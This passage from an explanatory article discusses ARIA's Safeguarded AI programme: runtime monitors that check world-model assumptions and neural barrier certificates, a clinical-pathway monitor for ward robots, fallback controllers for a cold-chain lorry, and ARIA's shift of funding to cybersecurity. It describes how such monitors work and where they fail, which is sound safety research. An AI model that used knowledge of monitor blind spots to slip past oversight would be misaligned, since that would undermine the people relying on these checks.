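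That complaint matters little for a project limited to routing medicines. But a pharmaceutical supply chain is not entirely the kind of task Ammann has in mind, because it can depend on a decision by the only factory that makes an ingredient, which does not average out the way demand from a million patients does.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the position paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects to test it.

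### Monitoring the system in use

A guarantee holds only while the assumptions in the world model hold, and a monitor can check them while the system is in use. If the proof assumes that the reading rises by at most 0.3°C an hour and it rises by 0.6°C, the certificate no longer applies, even though every pack may still be below 8°C. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the developers really believed they had a guarantee. This view overlooks the guarantee's dependence on those assumptions.

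#### Clinical pathways for ward robots

Hospitals' clinical pathways already contain much of what a monitor would need. They set out a patient's care over time, including when to give medicines, when to take measurements and what the results should be. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating these pathways into signal temporal logic. A robot on the ward would then check the patient's care against the formulas, which it could not change because clinicians would write the pathways.

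In one example, a patient with high blood pressure takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. The pathway requires five blood pressure readings a day, all between 110 and 140, and a fall in pressure one to three hours after each pill. For each violation, the monitor reports the severity and, separately, its confidence that the violation is real. In an invented day of data, a reading of 152 at 08:55 has a margin of −12, because it is 12 above the upper limit, and a confidence of 0.94. At 15:00 a measurement stops early, and the monitor attributes this to the device because its software became inactive at the same moment.

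At 21:02, two minutes after the scheduled dose, the pill dispenser opens again. The monitor assigns tampering a confidence of only 0.42, alerts a clinician and locks the dispenser. Franchini and colleagues explain this partly by the lack of a fall in blood pressure after the extra pill. But the pathway allows three hours for that fall, so the monitor could not detect its absence until just after midnight. Only the rule of two doses a day can justify an alarm at 21:02.

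Nobody has yet tried the proposed design with patients. Its confidence scores rely on the assumption that new readings behave like past ones. Franchini and colleagues admit that this assumption is often false around clinical events, when a reliable alarm matters most.

#### Checking a certificate during use

Developers can also use a monitor to postpone part of the proof until the system is running. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for barrier functions. A barrier function is zero or above in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Its value can never drop from zero or above to below zero as the system moves, so the system never becomes unsafe. When the barrier function is a neural network, though, it may break these conditions in some states, and checking every state takes too long.

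Most of a full check is unnecessary, because a system visits only a tiny part of its state space. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, a full check covers a trillion points, while a check along one path covers about 100. At each reading, the monitor computes every state the system could soon reach and checks the certificate only there. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning before the system reaches the states where it failed.

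To warn in time, the monitor must look ahead by two intervals between readings plus the time the fallback takes, and it must finish the calculation within one interval. If the lorry sends a reading every ten minutes and needs an hour to reach a cold store, the monitor must look 80 minutes ahead and finish the calculation in under ten minutes.

Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the method on a satellite approaching another spacecraft. Spacecraft follow well-known equations, which makes it easier to calculate where they could go next. For the lorry, the monitor would need limits on traffic and weather, and if those limits are wrong, the warning may come too late. The monitor may also give false alarms, because it checks some states that will never occur.

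#### When stopping is not safe

A warning is useful only if the system has something safe to do next. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, and they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Backup actions can also be risky. If a lorry stops at the roadside, its cargo keeps warming, and if the ward robot locks its dispenser after a false alarm, it could withhold the patient's next dose.

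For the lorry, the backup could be a fixed rule to drive to the nearest cold store with space. The verifier then only has to prove that the main policy always leaves the backup able to rescue the load, which is easier than proving that every decision leads to a good outcome. Ammann describes a design of this kind, in which the verifier checks just two steps ahead and hands control to the backup if the main policy would otherwise make a rescue impossible.

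In the shipment case, the logger reads 6.7°C at noon and the reading rises by 0.3°C an hour, so a pack half a degree warmer than the reading reaches 8°C at 14:40. If the nearest cold store is an hour away, the lorry has to turn by 13:40. With a decision every ten minutes, the verifier calculates at 13:30 that two more steps would take the lorry past that deadline, and the backup takes over at 13:40.

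This timetable leaves no time for traffic delays. It also depends on the cold store having space, and on a very hot day many lorries may need it at once. The heat that makes the carrier need the backup can therefore also make the backup fail, so the company has to verify it under those conditions.

### How far practice has come

Pharmaceutical supply chains are still a long way from letting a verified AI system act by itself. In ARIA's report, the SAILS team sets out six steps towards that:

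1. Bring the data from planning, quality, manufacturing and logistics together.
2. Document how people make decisions and what a good result looks like.
3. Introduce monitoring tools that inform people but decide nothing.
4. Add predictions of future risks.
5. Have the AI recommend actions, with people approving or rejecting each one.
6. Automate suitable decisions.

The last step needs formal safety requirements, risk limits, and a world model that experts have checked against extensive historical data. Most companies run into obstacles much earlier. Data may exist only on individual machines, and suppliers may be unwilling to share theirs. Some firms are too busy replacing their main business software to take on an experiment. The team therefore chose to start with pilots that need little new hardware and in which the logic behind decisions is clearer.

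SAILS planned pilots with multinational companies in 2026 to test whether its most promising applications are feasible and safe. According to the web page of the ARIA programme, which Ammann now directs, the team is working with industrial partners to build and test systems, but the page gives no pilot results. AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham have a separate project under the same programme. The university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* page lists it as active until 30 November 2027 and also gives no results.

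ARIA has meanwhile redirected its funding in two separate decisions. In November 2025 it stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI that could use its verification tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. This helps answer critics who doubt that AI will make formal methods practical soon enough, but only for writing models and proofs, because better AI does not by itself reveal how a supplier will behave in a shortage.

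The 2026 decision affects medicines more directly. ARIA cancelled the planned second phase of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes such as transport, and made cybersecurity the main focus instead. It had wanted to show that AI systems with quantitative guarantees could be much safer to deploy than general-purpose chat models. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out. It now thinks tools with guarantees are needed most urgently in cybersecurity.

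Dalrymple had already given another reason to favour software: results come back much faster than in other fields. Software also avoids much of the problem Dickson describes, because a proof about a program covers the program itself, whereas a proof about a shipment covers only a model of it. ARIA does not cite this second advantage, and its explanation does not suggest that the supply-chain work had failed.

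In May 2026, Ammann's programme called for cybersecurity proposals, and it is now backing eight projects with £22 million. It still lists supply chains and clinical trials among the areas where it might demonstrate its tools. First-phase projects will run to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extending a few that have made exceptional progress. Without an extension, SAILS would need money from its industrial partners or other funders for the remaining steps.
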